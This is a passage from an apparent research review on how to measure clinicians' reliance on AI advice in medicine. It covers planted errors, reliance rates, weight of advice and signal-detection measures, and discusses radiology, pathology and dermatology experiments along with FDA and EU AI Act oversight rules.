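A plain count also treats a forgotten clinic visit as equal to a double dose of an anticoagulant, so researchers may want to weight the errors. Doctor C does best under any set of weights, because the other doctors also missed the ibuprofen and each made at least one other error. Doctor A ranks below Doctor B only if the panel considers the double dose more harmful than the untreated clot and the skipped visit combined.

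Adding up the weights assumes that each error does the same harm whatever else is in the plan. This is doubtful here, because ibuprofen is more dangerous with too much enoxaparin than with none. If the panel doubled the ibuprofen weight for Doctor A and lowered it to 1 for Doctor B, both would score 12.

Researchers could start from existing ratings, such as the mild, moderate and severe harms in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. They would still have to decide whether a severe harm counts three times or 30 times as much as a mild one. They should therefore also publish the results for each component, so that readers can apply other weights.

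### A separate line for each missing item

The score sheet should follow the answer key, not the AI's plan. If it listed only the AI's recommendations, it would have no line for ibuprofen, and none of the three doctors would lose a mark for missing it. A separate ibuprofen line gives a doctor credit for either stopping the drug or ordering close monitoring, since the answer key accepts both.

Researchers fill in this line for the plan before the advice and again for the plan after it. There are four possible results.

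| Before the advice | After the advice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Dealt with | Dealt with | The doctor kept a necessary item that the AI had left out |
| Dealt with | Left out | The advice may have caused an omission error |
| Left out | Dealt with | The doctor noticed the problem on a second look |
| Left out | Left out | The doctor may have missed it with or without the AI |

The last result will probably be common, and researchers can interpret it only by comparison with doctors who never see the advice.

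The scoring sheet also needs space to record actions the doctor adds, because the answer key can't list them all in advance. For example, a doctor who distrusts the dose might order a second anticoagulant or an unnecessary hospital stay.

If doctors write their plans in their own words, someone has to compare the plans with the answer key without knowing which doctors saw the AI's advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, gave three family physicians the participants' diagnoses and the right answers but removed everything that could identify the study arm. The three agreed closely when scoring the diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement would probably be lower for whole management plans, where raters have to judge whether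 a vague instruction covers a specific action.

### Reliance on the AI and on oneself

How often clinicians agree with the AI doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Raees and Papangelis's review therefore excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changed decisions. They found no agreed set of measures even among the 22 studies they kept.

Two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed are useful because they cover only decisions where following the AI could change the result for better or worse. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often clinicians accept a correction, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist an error:

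RAIR = decisions changed to the AI's right answer / all decisions where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = decisions where the clinician kept the right answer / all decisions where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while one who never changes an answer has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%. When advice is partly wrong, researchers calculate the rates by component, so one plan can count toward both. If a doctor first chooses the right dose but forgets the follow-up visit, the response to the thrombosis advice counts toward self-reliance (RSR) for the dose and AI reliance (RAIR) for the visit.

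*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used both rates to study CORA, an assistant for dermatology. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question, and cites the passages it used, so its citations serve as the explanation. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all but three of them past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

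Across the 736 decisions, the share of right answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

| | All decisions | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The overall rates suggest that physicians accepted about two-thirds of the corrections they needed and resisted about two-thirds of the errors. But they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with only two of 25 when they saw no support for it.

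These errors were CORA's own, not planted, so they were realistic but scarce. Only 48 of the 736 decisions could test whether physicians resisted a wrong answer, and the 95% confidence interval for RSR is wide (51.0% to 78.4%). The intervals for the two citation groups are also wide (17.2% to 52.6% with support and 79.2% to 100% without), but they don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

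It is less certain that the citations caused it. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, after seeing that answer, and nobody assigned supportive citations at random. A physician already inclined to accept the answer may have read the passages more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. Chanda and colleagues suggest experiments that would pair right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage.

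The RSR figures imply that physicians gave up 17 right answers (48 minus 31), but Chanda and colleagues count 23 harmful reversals and don't explain the difference. RSR covers only decisions where CORA was wrong, so in the other six reversals the physician and CORA should both have been right at first. The published percentages imply that in four of those six, the physician had judged that a citation supported CORA's answer. It would be odd to drop a right answer just after seeing it confirmed. These reversals may be slips, or the analysis may have left some decisions out of the 48. If all six belonged there, RSR would be 31 of 54, or 57.4%.

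Neither rate covers decisions where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong. The dermatology study had 44 such decisions, and the physician didn't reach the right answer in any of them. Some physicians might have reconsidered if CORA had not also given a wrong answer.

An explanation can raise one rate and lower the other, as showing similar examples did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with lists of influential features (99% confidence interval), and RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). The directions are fairly clear, but either effect could be trivial or large.

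### Doses and other numbers

With a dose, a doctor can also follow the AI part of the way. Suppose a doctor first chooses 70 mg of enoxaparin a day, sees the AI's 140 mg and settles on 100 mg. The weight of advice measures the size of this shift:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In this example, the score is (100 − 70) / (140 − 70), or 0.43, so the doctor moved 43% of the way to the wrong dose. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The best score is 0 when the AI's dose is wrong and 1 when the AI's dose is right and the doctor's initial dose is wrong, so researchers should not average scores across right and wrong advice.

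*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with the measure. It is undefined when the initial answer equals the advice. It exceeds 1 when people go beyond the advice and is negative when they move away from it. Researchers often replace such values with 1 or 0, which can hide strong reactions. The measure is also unstable when the initial answer is close to the advice. For example, a doctor who goes from 138 mg to 130 mg after seeing advice of 140 mg gets a weight of −4.

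An alternative version always stays between 0 and 1:

normalized weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

But this version ignores direction. A doctor who lowers the dose from 70 to 60 mg after seeing the AI's recommendation of 140 mg scores 0.11, as if the doctor had raised the dose slightly in response to the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues used the normalized weight in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average, the experts' second estimate was about halfway between their first one and the AI's (a normalized weight of 0.51).

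The experts gave less weight to worse advice but did not ignore it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a coefficient of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

An expert who moves only part of the way toward the AI's estimate can still go from a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives an average normalized weight of 0.62 for the cases where experts crossed to the wrong side, so many of these experts had not simply copied the AI's figure.

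### The choice of denominator

In 67 of their 560 estimates with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% cutoff. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. As a share of the 67 changes, the rate would be 57%.

Neither figure shows how often the experts resisted wrong advice, because the study does not report how many times an expert's first estimate was right and the AI's advice was wrong. If there were 100 such cases, the experts resisted in 62% of them. If there were 200, they resisted in 81%.

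In the dermatology study, physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35.4% of the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The lower figure can help a hospital estimate how many new errors the system may add to its workload. But it would fall if CORA became more accurate, even if physicians were no better at noticing its errors.

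Studies that divide by all decisions can report similar rates by coincidence, for instance if one has a poor AI with careful clinicians and another has a good AI with careless ones. This weakens Rosbach and colleagues' suggestion that automation bias is much the same across specialties, which they base on earlier medical studies finding rates similar to their own, from 6% to 11%.

Counting harmful changes also leaves out their size. The pathology experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown, and made 19 harmful changes both with and without it. But in these cases their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Studies of drug doses should similarly report how far the final dose was from the right one.

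### Telling unsafe advice from safe advice

Clinicians can catch more errors by rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal-detection theory separates this general tendency to reject advice from the ability to tell wrong advice from right advice. It uses H, the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, and F, the share of right advice that they reject.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

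The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well clinicians tell wrong advice from right, and is 0 when they reject both equally often. The second, c, is positive when they lean toward accepting advice and negative when they lean toward rejecting it.

Suppose that a study tests the enoxaparin dose with three different explanations. These numbers are invented.

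| | Reject the wrong dose (H) | Reject the right dose (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| States the kidney threshold | 65% | 20% | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Warns that the AI can be wrong | 65% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Fluent and confident | 35% | 11% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The kidney threshold and the general warning both raise the share of wrong doses that doctors catch to 65%. Only the threshold improves doctors' ability to tell right doses from wrong ones (d′), because doctors who read the warning also reject many more right doses. The fluent explanation doesn't change d′ but makes doctors more willing to accept any dose.

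The dermatology results allow a rough calculation of this kind for decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and only one of them was right. When no citation was judged supportive, d′ was about 0.99 and c about −0.91. When at least one was, d′ was about 0.34 and c about 0.56. The large change in c means that physicians were much more willing to reject CORA's answers, right or wrong, when they saw no support for them. The change in d′ is less reliable, since one more harmful reversal in the group without support would have lowered that group's d′ from 0.99 to 0.76. The figures partly reflect the physicians' own knowledge, because a physician with the right answer usually has better reasons to keep it.

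When the advice leaves out an item, doctors have nothing to reject, so researchers must define the two rates differently. For the ibuprofen, H could be the share of doctors who deal with it, and F the share who change the painkiller in a matching case where the patient takes a safe one. Researchers also need a small correction when doctors reject all or none of the advice, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of decisions.

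### Why the test needs an unaided arm

Clinicians can make the same mistake as the AI without having followed it. Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often this happens in a trial with 13 family physicians, who held 260 voice consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses. A random draw decided whether the physician could see these suggestions or they stayed hidden (the unaided arm).

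The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these 51 (56.9%). Physicians also matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47 consultations where a wrong suggestion was hidden (40.4%), so most of the agreement might have occurred without the display rather than through over-reliance. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so if a physician failed to ask an important question, both could easily reach the same wrong diagnosis.

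After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the increase was 17.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8; p = 0.09). The trial's results are therefore consistent with the wrong suggestions having a large effect or no effect.

Physicians also agreed more often with right suggestions when they could see them, in 73 of 140 consultations compared with 47 of 120. If every suggestion that was not wrong was right, they matched 82% of the visible right suggestions and 64% of the hidden ones. This increase of about 18 points is close to the one for wrong suggestions, so seeing the assistant's opinion may have drawn physicians toward it whether or not it was correct. They still benefited overall, because more of the suggestions were right than wrong. They included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65%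 without it.

A visible suggestion could change the physician's next question, and so change the assistant's input and later suggestions. The consultations with wrong suggestions may therefore differ between the two arms in other ways, a problem that planted errors would avoid. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

In the thrombosis case, researchers choose in advance which wrong dose the AI's plan will include, so they can also count how many doctors prescribe that dose without any advice. If 30% prescribe it without advice and 45% prescribe it after seeing the plan, the advice accounts for only 15 of the 45 percentage points.

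Recording each doctor's first answer does not fully replace an unaided arm. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may change an answer simply because they look at the question again. In the pathology experiment, the experts' estimates would probably have varied a little after two weeks even without the AI, so ordinary variation may explain some of the 38 harmful changes. Researchers could estimate how many by having a group make both decisions without advice.

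### Confidence, time, checking and requests for help

Researchers also record how clinicians reach their decisions. Confidence is the easiest part to measure, and clinicians usually rate it on a five-point scale after each answer. A doctor who is certain of a wrong dose is less likely to check it later than one who has doubts. The pathology experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it, and they gave the AI's figures more weight when they felt more confident in the final estimate. This doesn't show that confidence led them to rely on the AI, since agreeing with it may itself make people more confident. Researchers can compare confidence with correctness for each component to see whether an explanation makes doctors more confident only in their right answers or also in their wrong ones.

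Time mainly measures how much the assistant slows clinicians down. In the primary care trial, the average consultation lasted 364 seconds with the assistant and 329 without, an increase of 10.7%. Consultations can take longer because clinicians are checking carefully or just because they have more text to read, so researchers also need to know what clinicians looked at.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, recorded participants' use of the AI's explanations separately from their use of the underlying evidence. Participants who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more often and the evidence less often, though both relationships were fairly weak. Their questionnaire answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. It's therefore better to log which test results and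 references doctors open than to ask them which ones they opened.

Some doctors will want to call a pharmacist before they decide. Researchers who force them to choose a dose lose this information, and those who count the call as a wrong answer penalize sensible behavior. Researchers can record requests for help as a separate result, as long as they also count the requests doctors make when the advice is correct. A doctor who queries every dose would catch all the errors but take up much of the pharmacist's time.

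### The effect of an explanation

The effect of an explanation is the difference in results between clinicians who see it and the comparison group that sees only the advice. Researchers calculate it separately for wrong and right advice:

effect on wrong advice = share right with the explanation − share right without it, where the AI is wrong

effect on right advice = share right with the explanation − share right without it, where the AI is right

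Researchers should report the two effects side by side. They also need to allow for the tendency of each clinician's decisions to resemble one another. Chanda and colleagues did this by resampling physicians rather than individual decisions when they calculated their confidence intervals.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the effect on wrong advice was −2.3 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). That interval runs from roughly a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 4, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The paper also tested whether explanations changed people's willingness to follow the AI differently for right and wrong advice, and found no clear difference (p = 0.387). If the explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong, people should have followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

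Reporting the two effects separately also lets readers work out what would happen with a more accurate AI. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right decisions by 15 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the advice is right. In a test where half the advice is wrong, the overall share of right decisions rises by 6 points. If only 4% of the advice is wrong, about the error rate of the cancer assistant, the share falls by 2.3 points, because the small loss applies to nearly every case. But if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the explanation would still reduce harm overall.

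## The view that explanations let clinicians catch errors

A doctor who reads only "enoxaparin, 70 mg every 12 hours" can either trust the AI or work out the dose from scratch. If the AI also gives its reasons, the doctor can check them. For example, if the AI adds that this dose is for patients with a creatinine clearance of at least 30 mL/min, the doctor can look in the chart, see that the patient's clearance is 24, and reject the dose. Checking one claim takes less work than solving the whole problem, and it doesn't require much trust in the AI.

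Explanations should be especially useful when the advice is partly wrong. If the faulty step in the reasoning concerns the dose, for example, the doctor can correct the dose and keep the diagnosis, the drug and the follow-up visit. A doctor who suspects an error but sees no explanation doesn't know where to look, and may discard the whole plan.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasons let clinicians catch errors. Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, says in LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) that "a good AI answer is not just correct, but verifiable." His colleague Boj Friedrich Hoppe adds that physicians must be able to see which findings support a diagnosis and what is uncertain.

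An explanation can help a doctor catch an error only if it includes the step that fails, and the doctor reads it and has access to the fact that contradicts that step. When the error is an omission, the explanation often doesn't meet the first condition, because the reasons for a plan seldom mention what the plan leaves out. In the thrombosis case, the faithful explanation pointed to the ibuprofen only because it stated that the system had not used the medication list.

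### The experiment with 101 radiologists

The best-known recent evidence for the view comes from an online experiment that Spitzer and colleagues ran in late 2025. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each consisted of a short text and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis.

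The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a bare answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasons. The researchers didn't edit GPT-4's output, so the mistakes in it were the model's own.

One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step version correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye, and cited the long blindness as a sign that the disease had begun there. The list started with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, and did not include melanoma.

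Even the correct version gave a flawed reason for its diagnosis. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it cited the removal of the eye to obtain tissue, but the case description gave no result from that tissue. A radiologist who noticed this would have found a fault in the explanation of a correct diagnosis.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
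| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with the unaided group (95% confidence interval) | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
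| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The unaided group had 24 radiologists. In the last four rows, a radiologist counts as following the AI's list only if their answer matched the first diagnosis on it.

Step-by-step reasons helped most. Radiologists who saw them were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare answer (0.3 to 14.2). The second comparison matters more for this view because it shows what the reasons add, but it is less certain. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the bare answer was significant only at the 10% level.

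### Where the gain came from

The 7.2-point gain supports the view only if it came from cases where the AI was wrong. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses, raising the number it got right from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, so the radiologists in that group had slightly better advice as well as more reasons.

The published percentages and group sizes are enough to reconstruct the number of decisions behind them.

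| | Bare answer | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 480 | 460 |
| The AI was right | 360 | 368 |
| The radiologist followed it | 320 (88.9%) | 340 (92.4%) |
| The AI was wrong | 120 | 92 |
| The radiologist followed it | 34 (28.3%) | 28 (30.4%) |

The AI was right and the radiologist agreed with it in 66.7% of all decisions in the bare-answer group (320 of 480) and 73.9% in the step-by-step group (340 of 460). This 7.2-point difference is the entire reported gain, so the cases where the AI was wrong added almost nothing. About 4.6 of the points came from the AI's extra right diagnosis, and the other 2.6 came from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often.

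Radiologists were also no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasons. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 28.3% in the bare-answer group. The margin of error on this difference is about 12 points even if every decision were independent. The AI also did not make its mistakes on exactly the same cases in both formats. A modest benefit is still possible, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate one.

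According to LMU Munich's summary, step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognize errors. That is true only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When given that list, radiologists followed 63.3% to 80.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis may also fail to find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists. If the AI's 80% accuracy is the right comparison for the step-by-step group, that group gave fewer than 368 right answers. Of these, 340 came from following right advice, so the radiologists found the right diagnosis in fewer than 28 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong. In at least about four in ten of those 92 decisions, they rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gave a different wrong one. On the same figures, the step-by-step group's overall accuracy was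 between 74% and 80%, and the unaided group's was between about 62% and 68%.

Reasons may still have helped some radiologists find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. Right answers on cases the AI got wrong made up about the same share of all decisions in both groups, but there were only four such cases with step-by-step reasons and five with the answer alone. The success rate on these cases could therefore have been up to a quarter higher with reasons. With so few cases, one unusually easy or hard patient could account for the difference.

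The radiologists also showed little sign of checking each step when the explanation was faulty. Eight of the 16 right diagnoses in the step-by-step format came with an explanation that the study classed as incorrect. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty explanations should have led at least some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may have recognized the right diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the text. Acceptance was lower with faulty explanations in the other two formats, but in the bare-answer group this result comes from only two cases.

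Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for differences in advice quality between formats in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the AI's answer alone. But this doesn't show that they caught more errors, because accepting correct advice more often could produce the same advantage. In the cases where the advice was correct, the reconstructed counts give an odds ratio of 1.5.

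Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The unaided group got 77.6% of these cases right, the bare-answer group 89.6%, the list group 95.8% and the step-by-step group 94.0%. Step-by-step reasons had no significant effect here. The percentages fit a set of eight cases, and accuracy was so high that the AI was almost certainly right in all of them, so this check provides very little evidence about wrong advice.

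The list results are a problem for any general claim that explanations expose errors. The list also came with reasons, but radiologists followed its wrong first diagnosis more than twice as often as a wrong bare answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give the impression that nothing else is possible. They cite earlier psychology research in which people overlooked missing possibilities more easily when a diagram already listed many. In the melanoma case, even a radiologist who chose carefully among the five would have been wrong.

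The experiment also did not test whether reasons help clinicians correct one component and keep the others, since the diagnosis was the only component. It came closest with answers that were right but incomplete, such as "metabolic toxicity" for a patient with manganese poisoning. The researchers counted these as wrong, but found similar results when they counted them as right.

### Explanations of correct advice

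Other evidence for the view comes from physicians who are less used to reading images. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In a random half of the cases, arrows explained the advice by pointing to the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

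With the arrows, the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians rose by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.120). Radiologists had less room to improve, and Gaube and colleagues note that the radiologists gained more on the hardest case. The analysis covers only six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing for arrows to point to, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

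The benefit may depend on the advice's apparent source. In the study's statistical model, when the advice was labeled as coming from a radiologist, the odds of a right answer were 2.3 times as high with arrows as without. For advice labeled as coming from an AI, the model implies a ratio of about 1.3. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.139), so arrows may work equally well with both.

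All the advice in this study was correct and agreeing with it counted as a right answer, so a physician who accepted everything without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality and confirm the diagnosis themselves, or simply made the advice more convincing, and either would produce the same result. The scoring also counted agreement "with a slight modification" as accurate, so a physician who accepted the diagnosis and added a mistake could still get full marks.

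Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show participants any wrong advice. They wanted to test an ideal system, and they worried that one wrong answer among only eight cases would make participants dismiss the advisor as incompetent. They also expected that physicians would have followed wrong advice, because participants in their earlier study with the same X-rays often did. So the study is good evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance among physicians with less training in the task, but it provides no evidence about over-reliance.

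### The view in American and European rules

American law relies on a version of this view. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The edition of 29 January 2026 replaced one from 6 January. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

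1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a healthcare professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

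The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

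These disclosures could help with the enoxaparin dose. If the software listed its inputs and creatinine clearance was not among them, a doctor would have good reason to check the patient's kidney function. A general account of how developers validated the algorithm would be much less useful, because it would be the same for every patient.

But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to do. None of the four criteria requires a test with planted errors or other evidence that clinicians catch errors when they review the basis for the advice. The misleading explanation in the thrombosis case misapplies the rule for moderate kidney impairment, but it still gives the doctor a basis to review.

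The FDA makes clear that, under the first criterion, software that analyzes X-rays, CT or MRI images remains a device however well its output is explained. Both radiology experiments therefore tested explanations for a kind of software that can't qualify for this exclusion. Software that calculates a drug dose from chart data is more likely to qualify, but neither experiment involved a dose.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Unlike the American criterion, which focuses on access to the basis of a recommendation, Article 14 explicitly addresses the risk that people will rely too much on the output even when they are supposed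 to be supervising it.

Article 14 does not require a test with planted errors either. A developer could warn users about automation bias and provide an override button without knowing how often clinicians reject wrong advice. The warning might only make clinicians reject more advice, whether right or wrong, as in the signal-detection example.

### Time and a reason to read

A common objection to vignette studies is that they give clinicians more time and a better reason to read explanations than they have at work. The radiology experiment is open to this objection because it set no upper time limit and required radiologists to spend at least ten seconds on each case. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check, so the final sample probably left out some of the least patient readers.

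The explanations were also unusually easy to check against the cases. Case descriptions averaged 55 words and step-by-step explanations averaged 189, so a radiologist could check every claim in a minute or two. In a hospital, the fact that contradicts the AI's advice may be in an old letter or a long table of test results, and the doctor may have other patients waiting.

Spitzer and colleagues can reply that step-by-step reasons still helped after they adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologists' answers. The advantage over the unaided group fell to 4.6 points but remained statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.1). This makes it less likely that the reasons helped only because radiologists spent longer on the cases. But the adjustment can't show what the same radiologists would have done in a hurry. They might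 have skipped the explanation, much as many participants in the trauma study answered before the recommendation appeared.

The FDA partly accepts the objection in its guidance. According to the National Law Review, the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it decides whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The same explanation could therefore count as reviewable in a clinic but not in an emergency room.

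Vignettes can also give clinicians less reason to read closely. The radiologists received no extra payment for accuracy, and no patient depended on their answers. A doctor about to prescribe an anticoagulant to a real patient may check the reasons more carefully than someone completing 20 online cases. Researchers could test the effect of time by randomizing both the time limit and the explanation, with right and wrong advice in each group. Spitzer and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and leave routine care to later field studies.

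The objection is stronger against the overall gain of 12.2 points than against the finding on wrong advice. Radiologists with unlimited time and very short cases followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as without them. A lack of time can't explain that result, and it would be surprising if busier doctors with longer charts did better.

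## The view that explanations persuade whether the advice is right or wrong

In the experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasons led them to accept more correct diagnoses but not to reject more wrong ones. This result would make sense if reasons mainly make advice more convincing. A fluent reason would then raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, helping in the first case and doing harm in the second. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) claims more generally that almost every kind of explanation researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

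*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best argument for this view by comparing language models' explanations with those of human colleagues. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, so the quality of a colleague's explanation is a clue to whether the conclusion is right. But a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong recommendations, so doctors who treat a good explanation as a sign of a good answer will trust the AI too much.

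A small increase in trust can be enough to change a decision. In the thrombosis case, suppose a doctor is 85% sure of the right dose, 70 mg once daily, and the only alternative considered is 70 mg every 12 hours, which the AI recommends. If the doctor believes that the AI is right 84% of the time, then under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) the doctor's confidence in the right dose falls to 52%, and the doctor keeps it. If a persuasive explanation raises the AI's assumed accuracy to 88%, confidence falls to 44%, and the doctor switches to the wrong dose. The same increase in trust would lead a doctor who was 85% sure of the wrong dose to switch to the right one if the AI recommended it.

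### Failing to help and doing harm

When the advice is wrong, an explanation can fail by leaving clinicians doing as badly as those who see the advice alone, or by making them do worse, as the persuasion view predicts. A comparison with unaided clinicians can't separate these outcomes, because it also includes the harm done by the advice itself.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

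Participants' baseline accuracy was 73.0% on two vignettes without AI. Six other vignettes came with an AI's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the AI's ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

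| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Ratings alone | Ratings with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

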